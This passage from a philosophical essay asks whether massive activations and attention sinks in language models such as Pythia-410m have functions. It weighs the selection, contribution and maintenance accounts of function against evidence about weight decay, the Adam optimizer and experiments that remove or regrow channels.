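Philosophers have started to apply these theories to trained networks, mostly to decide what their internal states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training is a form of selection that stabilizes the roles of a model's internal states, so that training a model to prefer accurate answers gives some of its states the function of carrying information about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* doubts that language models have the right history of selection to acquire such functions. It concludes that states in pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that such theories became credible as accounts of animals that had to find food and escape danger,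 and that they lose this credibility when applied to systems selected to produce adequate language.

This debate does not seem to have covered massive activations, so applying its accounts to them extends those accounts. This is easier in one respect, because a channel can have a function without representing anything. Channel 357 can serve as an example. It is one of the three large channels in Pythia-410m, and which channels are large varies from seed to seed.

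Removal tests correspond to the contribution account. Li's clamping experiment shows that Pythia relies on the three channels as a group. But a removal test cannot distinguish a contribution from entanglement, as the toy network with the cancelling offsets c and b showed. To establish a function on this account, researchers also have to identify what the channels contribute. For the outliers in OpenCLIP, the contribution was a fixed key and value. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that understanding a part requires finding its contribution to the behaviour of the whole.

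The selection account requires knowing how the channel formed. Strict versions require a lineage of copies, which a single network does not have. Looser versions also accept learning by trial and error, in which successful behaviours become more frequent. Gradient descent fits the looser versions, since it changes a weight because of that weight's effect on the loss.

Mayer's advice not to treat a flipper as a single trait helps here. Nothing favoured the number 357 over 110, so the location of the large value remains an accident. Any head start the channel had by chance was available for co-option. The growth that followed is an adaptation if training enlarged the channel because a larger value lowered the loss. The attention heads' adjustments to the resulting key are also adaptations. "Exaptation" fits the head start, but not everything that training later built on it.

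On the maintenance account, a feature of a network has a function if training maintains it against weight decay. This account fits networks better than organisms in one way, because a trait can persist in a species when no alternative arises, whereas decay acts on every weight it applies to at every step. The account also sensibly implies that the toy offsets c and b have no function, since decay slowly removes them.

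On the maintenance account, a part can have a function without making the network better than one that never had the problem the part corrects. Suppose the gradient maintains the weights of the late Llama-2-7B block that cancels the massive activations. Cancelling is then the function of those weights, even though the network needs it only because it has massive activations in the first place.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues against using training history to identify functions in AI systems. It defines a system's "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. A component's function is its contribution to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the contribution. For example, certain minerals in the concrete that Romans used in seawater form plates that resist fracture. On this view, forming those plates was the minerals'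 function, even though the Romans didn't know about it. According to the abstract, this account suits interpretability research, which mostly aims to explain how models perform the tasks people use them for.

The choice matters for massive activations. If they dampen gradients, as Chen and colleagues propose, they can do so only during training, so damping cannot be their function in deployment, however important it was earlier. Someone trying to train a new model without massive activations still has to account for damping, though someone repairing a finished model can ignore it.

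### Whether the optimizer keeps a channel because it is useful

McClendon and colleagues' measurements are a harder test for the maintenance account. In Pythia, weight decay was about a hundred times stronger than the plain gradient's push on the large channels, and the gradient outweighed decay only after Adam rescaled it. The channels may therefore persist because of the optimizer rather than because they are useful.

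Adam rescales a gradient that comes from the loss, so without a consistent gradient it has nothing to amplify. Population size plays a similar part in evolution. An advantage of 0.01% is too weak for selection to act on in a population of a thousand, but not in a population of a million. The trait persists in the larger population because it is useful. The population's size only determines how small a benefit selection can act on.

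The plain gradient also does not reveal how far the channels would shrink without Adam. Suppose the loss depends on a weight w as ½k(w − 1)², so that the best value is 1. The relative push towards larger values is k(1 − w)/w. With plain gradient descent and decay of strength λ, the weight settles at

w = k/(k + λ)

Both weights in the next table feel a push of 0.0001 now, and λ is 0.01, roughly as in Pythia:

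| Steepness k | Weight now | Weight after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

The same measurement is compatible with losing 1% of the weight or 98% of it, because the push grows as the weight moves away from its best value. To find out what happens in Pythia, one would have to continue training it with plain gradient descent and the same weight decay. If the channels then shrank, a rise in loss would mean their size was useful, while an unchanged loss would mean Adam had been maintaining more size than the model needed.

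Adam can reverse a channel's net change as well as amplify it. Suppose three weights of size 1 write into a channel, and their gradients are 3, −1 and −1. Plain gradient descent shrinks the first weight three times as much as it enlarges each of the others, so their total falls. An idealized Adam moves all three by the same amount, so their total rises. Each weight still moves in the direction that lowers the loss, but the channel grows as a side effect of the equal steps. Researchers could check for this by comparing the direction of each channel's net update before and after Adam's rescaling.

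Nor does a weight have to be useful to survive decay. If its gradient is pure noise, an idealized Adam moves it up or down by η at random, and its typical size settles at

√(η/(2λ))

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Such a weight stays that size indefinitely even though nothing uses it. The force measurements are more informative than survival alone because they average over many texts, which cancels most of the noise. After rescaling, random channels had a force near zero, so the large channels evidently received a steadier force.

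McClendon and colleagues measured this steady push not only on channel 357 but also on channels that later lost more than 80% of their size. Training also corrected the length of the whole vector at the first token in much the same way whether one channel or sixteen had lengthened it. If the large channels have a function under the maintenance account, they share it, and it is to add to that length. Channel 357, picked by chance, is one of several replaceable contributors.

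The push also cannot be a reward for damping gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in a weight would alter the current loss, and smaller gradients at later steps do not lower that loss. Selection among training recipes could still favour damping, because designers abandon recipes that make training unstable. Similarly, selection among species can favour traits that do not benefit the individual.

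### What recurrence can establish

Attention sinks appear in model after model, usually with massive activations and in different channels each time. This recurrence is evidence against pure chance. If a leftover had an even chance of forming in each run, it would form in all five of five runs only about 3% of the time. But recurrence doesn't show that sinks are useful, because a by-product of the architecture or the optimizer would appear every time, just as a useful structure would.

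Spandrels and the zigzags on mollusc shells recur as side effects of construction or growth. In neural networks, the causal mask produces a position signal even when the weights are random, before any part of the network could have learned to use it. The alignment of large values with single channels also seems to be a side effect, in this case of the Adam optimizer.

Evidence from regrowth, which McClendon and colleagues observed in their largest channel, has the same weakness. A by-product would also grow back, because its original cause is still there.

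It is more informative to change the proposed need and the proposed cause separately:

| Change | If the structure is useful | If it is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the need in another way, but leave the cause | It becomes rarer or disappears | It stays |
| Remove the cause, but leave the need | Another structure takes over, or performance falls | It disappears and nothing replaces it |

Attention sinks behave like useful structures. They persisted after changes to the normalization and the optimizer, but almost disappeared when each head had a gate that could switch the head off in some contexts.

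The great length of the sink token's vector is harder to classify. Giving every head a learned key and value prevented massive activations from forming, as expected if they supply a constant that the heads need. But heads that attend to a learned key also stop sending large gradients back to the first token, so this change may have removed the cause of the massive activations along with the need for them. Chen and colleagues came closer to separating the two by weakening only this returning gradient. The massive activations shrank but the sinks largely remained, as expected if much of the vector's length is a by-product of being attended to.
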